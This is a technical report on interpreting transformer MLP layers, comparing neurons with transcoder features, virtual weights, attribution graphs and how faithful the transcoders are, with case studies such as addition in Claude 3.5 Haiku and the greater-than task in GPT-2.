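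The most serious problem arises even in a plain, ungated MLP, as soon as the units are directions instead of neurons. In InceptionV1, σ acted on the units themselves, so a single weight could describe the link between two named neurons. The features that sparse autoencoders find in language models are typically combinations of a great many neurons, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain. To get from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it, we have to pass through all these neurons and their nonlinearities. If the later feature reads the layer's output along direction r, a small increase in the earlier feature d changes that reading at the rate

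Σ_k (r · u_k) σ′(w_k · x + b_k) (w_k · d)

where u_k is column k of W_out. The first and last factors come from fixed vectors, but the middle one, the slope of σ at neuron k, depends on the entire input. With ReLU, it is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others. If d reaches r through two neurons that contribute +1 and −1, its effect can be 1, −1 or 0, depending on which of the two are active.

Researchers can measure one feature's effect on another for a single input, but the result may not hold for the next input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a later feature that responds to a feature for Polish surnames. One measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but loses the information about each case.

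Explanations also have to be tested differently. The InceptionV1 team could smoothly vary the angle and radius of drawn curves, but text has few properties that can be varied this way. A common test for language models takes an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserts it into a run on "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer changes. Sharkey and colleagues observe that this finds the components responsible for the difference between the two answers, but not those responsible for what the answers share, such as both being cities.

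### How MLP layers came to be set aside

The Circuits thread grew out of earlier work in Distill on visualising what image classifiers respond to. Voss and colleagues write that many of their methods for studying weights were first used to interpret activations, in a 2018 article. The team began with tools made for images, but at the end of 2021 Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for language models.

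Their own project began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. They wanted to start with the simplest models, and attention heads raised problems that had not come up in InceptionV1 and were easier to study in isolation. They also acknowledged that they had had much less success with MLP layers, and called the omission a major weakness.

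If we hold the attention patterns fixed, an attention-only transformer is linear apart from normalisation, so we can expand it into a sum of paths from input tokens to output predictions and study each path separately. This led Elhage and colleagues to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They found similar heads in large models, so the results remained relevant despite the simplification. The same expansion doesn't work for an MLP, because an MLP is nonlinear. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that less than a third of the parameters could be understood without studying MLPs. In a note added in February 2023, Olah still described the lack of progress on MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness.

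### What is still specific to convolutional networks

Research on feature interactions has extended from image classifiers to language models. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. In the same year, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used transcoders in place of the MLP layers to trace connections through GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. Researchers have read algorithms directly from the original weights of a full-sized model only in convolutional networks. Pearce and colleagues, who wanted to work from weights again, named the studies of curve detectors as the closest in spirit to their own. They wrote that researchers had understood MLPs well only in special cases, such as small networks trained on mathematical problems.

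The difficulty also arises outside transformers. Anthropic reported on small, fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Such a network is easy to explain if it has no hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but the neurons in a hidden layer looked inscrutable. The team trained sparse autoencoders on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons and found features that resembled templates for different ways of drawing a digit. They saw none of the edges, lines or loops they would have expected in the early layers of a convolutional network. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once, so the templates may just have been clusters of similar drawings.

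The team suspected superposition, but thought that small models might also lack clear abstractions. A third possibility is that InceptionV1's neurons were easier to understand partly because of convolution. A neuron that takes input from only a small window, and has the same weights everywhere in the image, can learn little besides parts of objects. But convolution can't be the whole explanation, because the later layers of InceptionV1 are convolutional too, and Olah's team understood far fewer of their neurons. The switch from images to text isn't the whole explanation either. Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 and 2016, researchers found neurons in recurrent networks, an older type of language model, that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

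Researchers now rarely describe the gap as one between two types of network. For Barez and colleagues, the "interpretability gap" is between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more specific gap in the field's methods. Sparse autoencoders and related methods decompose activations, but the weights and nonlinearities that turn one set of activations into the next get little attention.

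### Obstacles of principle and of tooling

Better or more efficient tools would overcome some of these obstacles. People and language models can name text features from examples, and a computer can calculate millions of virtual weights. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that removes layer normalisation from a model, although this means studying a slightly altered network.

Better tools won't produce a single number for a link whose strength really depends on the input. This includes connections through attention, through gates, and through an MLP whose neurons each carry parts of many features. Such links can still be explained. The InceptionV1 team explained the boundary detectors, whose response to fine texture also depends on context, by describing both cases. An explanation of an MLP may likewise have to state the conditions under which one feature affects another, which would make it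 longer than a diagram of weights.

It is less clear whether better methods would settle the choice of units. They could if a model computes with a definite set of features. But Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may be a useful way of thinking rather than a fact about how networks work. Neurons do have a definition, and the model applies its nonlinearity to each of them separately, so there is good reason to try them first, even if many have several meanings.

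## First choice of unit: the neurons themselves

Researchers who use the MLP's own neurons as units don't need to train a second network, and they avoid the errors it would introduce. A neuron's weights and bias determine exactly how it responds to any combination of inputs. It is less clear whether individual neurons have meanings simple enough to use in an explanation. Most researchers who trace circuits in language models have assumed they don't, but work from 2025 and 2026 has made neurons look more useful.

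### Detectors and their outputs

Grouping the terms of an MLP by neuron gives

MLP(x) = σ(w_1 · x + b_1) u_1 + σ(w_2 · x + b_2) u_2 + … + b_out

The input weights w_k determine when neuron k is active, and the neuron then adds a multiple of its output vector u_k to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) compares this to a memory, with w_k as the key and u_k as the value.

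The study used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For a sample of neurons from each layer, annotators read the passages that activated each neuron most and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the passages often shared a last word, while in higher layers they more often shared a topic. To interpret each neuron's output vector, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. They then checked whether the top-scoring token matched the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The tokens almost never matched in the lower layers, but the match rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

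The team also found that the layer's top-scoring token usually differed from the top-scoring token of every active neuron in it, so a layer's prediction comes from the sum of many outputs. In a second paper, published in 2022, Geva and colleagues reported that many output vectors each raise the scores of a recognisable group of tokens. They strengthened a few neurons whose outputs favoured harmless language, which cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

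Some neurons also recur when researchers train the same model again. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five copies of GPT-2, each trained from a different random starting point. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that consistently activated on the same inputs, and these neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some raised or lowered the scores of a particular set of tokens, while others switched off attention heads or changed how evenly the model spread its probability over next tokens.

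Token scores also describe only a minority of neurons. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) classified every neuron in three training runs of a 405-million-parameter model. Only about one in twelve changed the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, and most of these were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten had a smaller effect on the scores but contributed to the inputs of neurons in later layers. To interpret those, we have to compute their connections to later neurons.

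### How a neuron's input and output weights relate

A neuron can strengthen or weaken the feature that activates it. Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias detects a direction d of length 1 and has the output vector −0.5d. If the residual stream contains 4d, the neuron's activation is 4, so it adds −2d and leaves 2d. If the output vector were 0.5d, the neuron would add 2d and leave 6d.

Elhage and colleagues had noticed neurons of the first kind in 2021 and suggested that they delete information. Oh and colleagues investigated how common they are and whether training produces them. They trained GELU transformers with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, three times each, and also examined the released models GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo-1B. For each neuron they computed

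m_k = r_k · u_k

where r_k is the average gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the residual stream, taken over a sample of text. In an ungated MLP, r_k is roughly w_k scaled by the average slope of σ and adjusted for layer normalisation. A negative m_k means that the neuron's output tends to reduce whatever activates it. The weights alone nearly suffice to find the sign, since w_k · u_k agreed with m_k for 96–99% of neurons in the two larger sizes.

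In the 405-million-parameter model, m_k was negative for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute values, it was negative for 98.5%. The skew toward negative values appeared within the first few percent of training, before the values had grown large. It didn't appear in small models trained on the same text with its tokens in random order.

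To test whether training had matched particular input weights with particular output vectors, the team kept both sets fixed and shuffled the pairing 999 times. For each pairing, they measured the symmetry of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in its output for a small change in its input. Neuron k contributes u_k r_kᵀ to this matrix, and this contribution is symmetric if u_k points along r_k or directly against it. In every trained model, the Jacobian was more symmetric with the original pairing than with any of the shuffled ones, but this did not hold in untrained models. In the middle layers of the 405-million-parameter model, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons acting on their own input directions. The rest came from pairs of neurons in which each one's output affects what the other detects, an effect that a description of one neuron at a time misses.

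The team also shuffled the output vectors partway through training, then continued training. Each output vector turned towards the one that its new input weights had in an undisturbed run, while the input weights hardly changed. After the three earliest of four shuffles, the loss recovered fully, although the output vectors had only reached a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their targets. Training thus favours this pairing, but the model can do equally well with another. In trained models, reversing the output vectors that opposed their inputs shifted predictions towards common tokens, so the sign affects behaviour. Oh and colleagues do not explain why most neurons' output vectors oppose their inputs.

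Most recent language models use gated neurons, which makes the comparison harder. A gated neuron computes (w · x) σ(v · x), where v is the gate vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared w, v and the output vector u in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They called a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine similarity of w and u was above 0.5, and a depletion neuron if it was below −0.5. If v points in an unrelated direction, the effect is conditional. For example, v might detect that the next word should be a verb, while w and u both represent the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron strengthens any evidence for or against "review".

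In all 12 models, the median similarity of w and u was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Based on the neurons' positions, Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that early enrichment neurons help retrieve facts by adding related information about a concept, and that late depletion neurons remove information that is no longer needed. Gerstner and three colleagues followed this up in September 2026 with *Weakening Neurons*, whose subtitle refers to these neurons' "outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, the paper classifies gated neurons as strengthening or weakening by comparing the similarity of w and u with that of mismatched pairs.

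The trend across layers seems to contradict the results for GELU models, where negative values dominate early and positive ones appear mainly near the end. The gate may account for part of the difference. The smooth function in a SwiGLU neuron is slightly negative when its input is slightly negative. If v · x is −1, σ(v · x) is about −0.27, so with w · x = 4 the activation is about −1.1. A neuron whose w and u point the same way is an enrichment neuron by its weights, but it subtracts some of what w detects on every token where the gate is closed, meaning that v · x is zero or less. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) therefore separates a neuron's type from the state of its gate. It also classifies neurons by the sign of the product of w and u, weighted by the layer's normalisation constants, so it includes the many weakly aligned neurons that a cutoff of 0.5 leaves out.

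Small negative activations matter in ungated models too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) studied neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, much of this difference arose while the neurons' pre-activations were negative, where GELU outputs are small but not zero. Setting only these negative-side outputs to zero in a few neurons disrupted the model's grammar. A researcher who treats GELU like ReLU would count the neurons as switched off whenever their pre-activations were negative.

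Gated neurons can also have two meanings because their activations can be positive or negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Their activations were mostly near zero with occasional large values, nearly all of which occurred when the gate was open. In the neuron that the paper plots, the large values were positive and negative equally often, depending on the sign of w · x. Within each sign, neurons responded selectively to a single input direction. A list of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly should therefore separate the two signs, since the neuron adds its output vector in one case and subtracts it in the other.

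### Changing the activation function

Researchers can also try to train models whose neurons have clearer meanings. In *Softmax Linear Units*, published in 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

where z lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Each neuron's input is multiplied by its own weight. For a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature concentrated on one neuron keeps most of its strength, and a feature spread over many loses most of it. This should encourage the model to give each important feature its own neuron.

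SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so the team added a layer normalisation after it, which restored performance. In a blind comparison, people could find a plausible meaning for about 60% of the neurons in these models, compared with about 35% in ordinary ones. But the normalisation can also scale small activations back up, which lets the model keep using features spread over many neurons. The team found evidence that this happened and concluded that SoLU made some features easier to find and others harder. SoLU also makes each neuron's output depend on all the others in its layer, so a neuron's own weights no longer determine how it combines two features.

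### The case that neurons are good enough

An explanation might need only a few neurons even if many of them are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders underrated neurons because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after multiplication by W_out. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where no axis has a special meaning. Arora and Wu's team used the activations before that multiplication, which are what this report calls neurons.

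They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, "The parents" should lead the model to prefer "are" to "is", and "The parent" should lead it to prefer "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for choosing a circuit and 40 for testing it. The team ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the highest-ranked as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the original difference between the scores, and complete if removing it destroys that difference.

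When effects were estimated with integrated gradients, a standard method, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to a method called RelP closed the remaining gap. For a given input, RelP replaces every nonlinear operation with a linear one that produces the same output. For instance, it treats the sigmoid factor in SwiGLU, the attention patterns and the divisor in normalisation as constants. One backward pass then estimates the effect of every neuron. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position. These tests used the original model, so the linear approximation influenced only the choice of neurons.

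Any ranking by effect will arguably produce a small set of influential units, whether or not they are natural ones. This objection applies to *do we need sparsity afterall*, a LessWrong forum post that describes its results as "highly experimental". It reports that most neurons in Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic, but that ranking them by a change in activation multiplied by a gradient isolates a few with a large effect on the next token. The comparison by Arora and colleagues is stronger because they applied the same selection to several kinds of unit, and output coordinates did far worse than neurons.

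The same work also repeated an Anthropic study that had used transcoders on a different model. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team found 257 neurons with large effects on the answer. They manually chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the earlier study. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

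This is good evidence that some neurons have a consistent role in this task, but weaker evidence that neurons explain the whole computation, since the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. The group labels are also imprecise, since one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

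The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for the agreement task, the team removed the weakest of up to 500,000 connections per example. They had to keep about 100,000, or about 100 per neuron, to reach 80% faithfulness. RelP also computes the connections for one input at a time, so they cannot be used to predict how a neuron would respond if a second feature opened its gate or moved it past its threshold. Neurons are therefore much more useful for finding which parts of a model matter for a task than for learning how features interact.

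Polysemanticity also causes less trouble in a narrow test than in general. Sentences about parents and managers may involve only one of a neuron's five meanings, so the neuron behaves as if it had just one. If two such neurons are connected, the test shows what the weight between them does in these sentences, but not which of the 25 possible pairs of meanings matter in other text. A model can therefore use a small circuit for one task and still have extensive superposition across all the text it can process.

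### When to start with neurons

Neurons are a good starting point for studying a specific behaviour with a measurable outcome, such as a preference for one word over another. A researcher can find the most important neurons without training anything, and can repeat the analysis at different stages of a model's training without fitting new features each time. Arora and colleagues also argue that every new method for learning features should be compared with neurons, which would show how much the extra training gains. In a gated model, each neuron's positive and negative activations are worth examining separately from the start.

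The choice of neurons has failed if the circuit needs thousands of them to reproduce the behaviour, or if the model still performs the task without them. A neuron description has failed if it fits the strongest activations but not the moderate ones that supply most of the neuron's effect. Another bad sign is a neuron that belongs to circuits for unrelated tasks, especially if changing it for one task disrupts the others. If nobody can describe the neurons that produce most of the measured effect, the circuit locates the computation but doesn't explain how it works.

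## Second choice of unit: transcoder features

When neurons have too many meanings to explain a computation, the obvious alternative is to use features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One SAE can find features in an MLP's input, and another can find features in its output. But a connection between an input feature and an output feature runs through many neurons, so it changes from one input to the next. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP with a wider layer whose neurons serve as the features, which makes the connections between features fixed numbers. However, these connections belong to the replacement layer, which may not work the way the original MLP does.

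### Early attempts with SAE features

Researchers first tried to keep the SAE features and simplify the MLP between them. One attempt, in early 2024, approximated the MLP by its derivative. For a given token in a given text, the derivative of an SAE feature with respect to the MLP's input is a vector in the residual stream. Its dot product with each token's embedding estimates how much that token would raise the feature's activation. In a one-layer model with 1,024 neurons, one feature seemed to detect an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, but the calculation also picked out an unrelated Hindi character, which did activate the feature. For another feature, the approximation suggested that attention was irrelevant, while an intervention suggested that it mattered. In a two-layer model, the connections between the two layers' features were too dense to narrow a feature's causes to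 a short list.

Another approach was to bypass the neurons and fit a linear map from the features before an MLP to the features after it. In five layers of the small language model Pythia-70M, the linear map predicted between 78% and 99% of the features almost as well as a nonlinear one. A penalty on the map's weights then made the connections sparse enough to read. One output feature was approximately 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young". Another was approximately 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for the same words after a quotation, so it responded to "said" when it didn't follow a quotation.

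These weights summarise which features occur together in the data. The map would fit equally well if the MLP computed the output feature from something else that accompanies "former" and "old". The cutoff for a good fit was also arbitrary, and the features that fitted worst included some with very large activations.

### The transcoder and its connections

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders of the form

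z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP. A transcoder is itself an MLP, but it has many more neurons than the original and only a few of them are active at once. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error in predicting the MLP's output. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE can have the same form and the same penalty, but it learns to reproduce its input, so it contains no information about how the MLP turns its input into its output.

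Each feature i has an activation z_i, an encoder vector e_i (a row of W_enc), and a decoder vector d_i (a column of W_dec). The encoder vector corresponds to a neuron's input weights, and the decoder vector to its output vector.

To find the connection from feature i to a feature j in a later transcoder, we can follow what i adds to the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, feature j takes the dot product of its encoder vector e_j with the stream. If transcoders have replaced the earlier MLPs, the stream includes a term z_i d_i for every earlier feature. Feature i therefore contributes

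e_j · (z_i d_i) = z_i (d_i · e_j)

to the input of feature j. The activation z_i depends on the text, but d_i · e_j is fixed once training ends. This fixed product is the virtual weight from i to j.

Suppose e_j is (0.5, 1, −1) and feature j has a bias of −3. A feature A with decoder vector (1, 2, 0) has a virtual weight of 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5 to j, and a feature B with decoder vector (2, 1, 1) has a virtual weight of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If A and B both have an activation of 1, the input to j's ReLU is 2.5 + 1 − 3 = 0.5, so j is active. Either feature alone would leave the input below zero, so j acts as an AND of A and B. If A has an activation of 2 instead, it contributes 5 and activates j by itself, and B adds 1 to the input. As with neurons, the weights alone don't determine how A and B combine, but there is now one threshold to consider instead of thousands.

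A feature can also affect a later one at another position, through an attention head. Its contribution is then

z_i A_h[t, s] (e_j · W_h d_i)

where A_h[t, s] is again the head's attention from t to s, and W_h its matrix. The part in brackets is fixed, while the activation and the attention depend on the text.

A researcher can use fixed weights to work out what a feature detects without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with the text hidden. For one feature in layer 8, they traced the strongest contributions on a hidden passage back to features in the first layer, then multiplied those features' encoder vectors by the token embeddings to see which tokens activate them. The contributions came from a semicolon at the current position and, before it, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons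 in academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because first-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, their activations reveal much of the hidden text, so the team did not look at them in most of the other trials.

The transcoders were also about as good as SAEs by the usual measures. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. At the same sparsity, putting transcoders into the model harmed its predictions no more than putting in SAEs did, although they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

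### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

If every layer has its own transcoder, circuits can become long because successive layers often repeat and strengthen the same feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in layer ℓ of such a transcoder reads from the residual stream at layer ℓ, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

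ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a_k lists the activations of the features in layer k and W_k→ℓ holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. The activation function, JumpReLU, sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. To get the virtual weight between two features, we add up the decoder vectors that the earlier one writes before the later one reads, and take the dot product with the later one's encoder vector.

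On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. Merging makes circuits easier to read but can hide real steps. The single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not.

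Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original predicted the next token wrongly or with high confidence. A replacement that gives a different top prediction half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt.

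To make the correction, the team runs the original model on the prompt and copies its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, which then stay fixed. It also records the difference between each MLP's true output and the reconstruction, and adds this difference back as a constant. All activations and outputs then match those of the original model on that prompt. Nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next, because the transcoder has replaced the MLPs and the other nonlinear parts are frozen. The input to each feature is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and constants.

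An attribution graph draws these contributions as edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is

a_s w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_s→t adds up the effect of every path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The constants appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher who traces an output back to an error node can go no further. When the team gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

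The graph is exact for the corrected replacement only on the prompt it was built for. Like a tangent to a curve, it becomes less accurate away from that point. Researchers therefore test a graph by intervening in the original model. They usually reverse the sign of a group of features' activations, write the changed contribution into the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the rest of the model with its attention patterns held fixed. If the graph is right, this should change the features downstream of the group but not those on separate paths.

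A full graph can have millions of edges. An automatic procedure typically removes 90% of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because a researcher can run the model on every pair of two-digit numbers and see when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths. One path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum. In one of them, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 feed a feature for sums around 92. Together, the last digit and the approximate size determine the answer, 95.

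The combination features are necessary because contributions add before the threshold. Suppose a single feature took input directly from the two numbers and was active for every sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its value before the threshold is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs, and a later feature can then collect all the pairs with the same sum.

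The effects of interventions mostly matched the graph. Reversing the feature for a final 6 suppressed the combination feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but barely affected the estimate of size. The model then confidently answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The team therefore warned against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path, as expected.

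To look beyond this one prompt, the team computed virtual weights among the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of these weights made sense. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from the combinations 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Across all text, virtual weights are much harder to interpret, partly because many of them are interference weights between features that are never active together.

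Even here, ordinary text examples were misleading. One feature detects the combination 6 + 9, but because of what followed it in the examples, the team at first thought it detected sums ending in 5. Such mistakes are probably more common for features whose inputs nobody can list in full.

Addition also suits the method because most of the interesting computation happens in the MLPs. But when a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't explain why attention goes to that word, because the attention patterns are frozen. Graphs also show only active features by default. In Claude, features for known people suppress features for "can't answer", so the model may answer a question because a feature that the graph omits is inactive.

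### The greater-than task in GPT-2

An earlier analysis of neurons in GPT-2 small provides a check on transcoders. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed that a group of MLP neurons raises the scores of later years and lowers those of earlier ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues revisited the MLP in layer 10, which is important for this task. They ranked its neurons and its transcoder's features by how much their activations varied over 100 prompts with different years, then kept the highest-ranked units and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than neurons. The most important features each responded to years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years that follow. But adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about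 equally, sharply reduced performance, and the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the cross-layer method to the same task. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. It averaged 79 active features per token and had a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers, and measured how each one affected every possible year as they varied the year in the prompt.

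Some features favoured larger numbers, but they were less tidy than the neurons. The strongest input to the answer "18" raised years above 12, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the prompt's year, so it could support 62 as an answer even when the prompt's year was 90. Another feature was active only when the prompt's year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

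The graph also contained an unexpected feature that raised even numbers and lowered odd ones after an odd year. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as after "pros and". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, but it has no clear counterpart in the neuron analysis and no obvious use in this task.

The replication shows that the method finds relevant features with much less manual work than the original study required. It is weaker evidence that the transcoder uses the same algorithm as the MLPs. The researchers chose the features from a single prompt, and averaging over prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might remove many of the odd ones. The researchers also measured each feature's effect in isolation, and for several features this effect did not match the text that activated them.

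### Describing features from their connections

An attribution graph is only useful if someone can label its features, and a large transcoder has too many to label by hand. The usual solution is to show a language model the passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose two methods that also use the feature's connections.

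WeightLens describes a feature starting from the weights. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by every token embedding and keeps the tokens whose scores are far above the rest, by at least four standard deviations in GPT-2. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and drops those that don't activate the feature. The remaining tokens, reduced to their dictionary forms, are the description. WeightLens can also add the tokens whose output scores the feature raises, but it cannot verify these.

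The method describes features without a dataset or a second language model. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that its descriptions are as good as or better than those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens. The final check matters because a large virtual weight may have no effect when the model processes real text. It also limits the method, because a feature that responds to a word only in certain contexts may not activate on the word alone.

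CircuitLens deals with features that depend on context. It samples 100 passages from the whole range of a feature's activations, not just the strongest. For each passage, it uses the attention formula above to find the earlier words that contributed most, and hides the others. It can also mark the words that the feature influenced in the text the model generated next. A language model then has to describe only the relevant words.

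If a feature has several meanings, CircuitLens tries to separate them by cause. For each passage, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the feature's activation. It compares two passages by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either, and groups passages with similar lists into clusters. The language model describes each cluster separately and then combines the descriptions. Two passages about different subjects can end up in the same cluster if the same components activated the feature, a connection that comparing their wording would miss. The causes come from the transcoder, so the descriptions depend on how well it approximates the model.

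### Does the transcoder follow the layer's mechanism?

A transcoder learns to produce the same output as the MLP, but its training loss does not require it to compute that output in the same way. Suppose two features always appear together in the training text. The MLP might use one while the transcoder uses the other. Their outputs would agree on all of that text but differ if someone switched off one of the features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey from 2026, attributes this objection to Olah. Ameisen and colleagues accept it in *Circuit Tracing*, which Olah co-authored. They write that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function that fails on other inputs.

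They reply that training on varied text and having to reproduce every MLP's output, not just the final prediction, should make such differences less likely. They also treat the graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. If an intervention in that model has the predicted effect, the result is evidence about the model, wherever the hypothesis came from.

For pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. Making the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement produced effects with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The tests in the case studies were also easy to pass, because they usually changed whole groups of features and used the layers where the effect was largest. They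 support the broad outline of a circuit much better than the strength of any single edge.

Tests that compare only outputs can't show whether a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the MLP it replaces. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) used transcoders to replace all 12 MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The model's accuracy on a set of icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. This is much better agreement than Anthropic achieved on language, but transcoders with a different mechanism from the MLPs could achieve it too.

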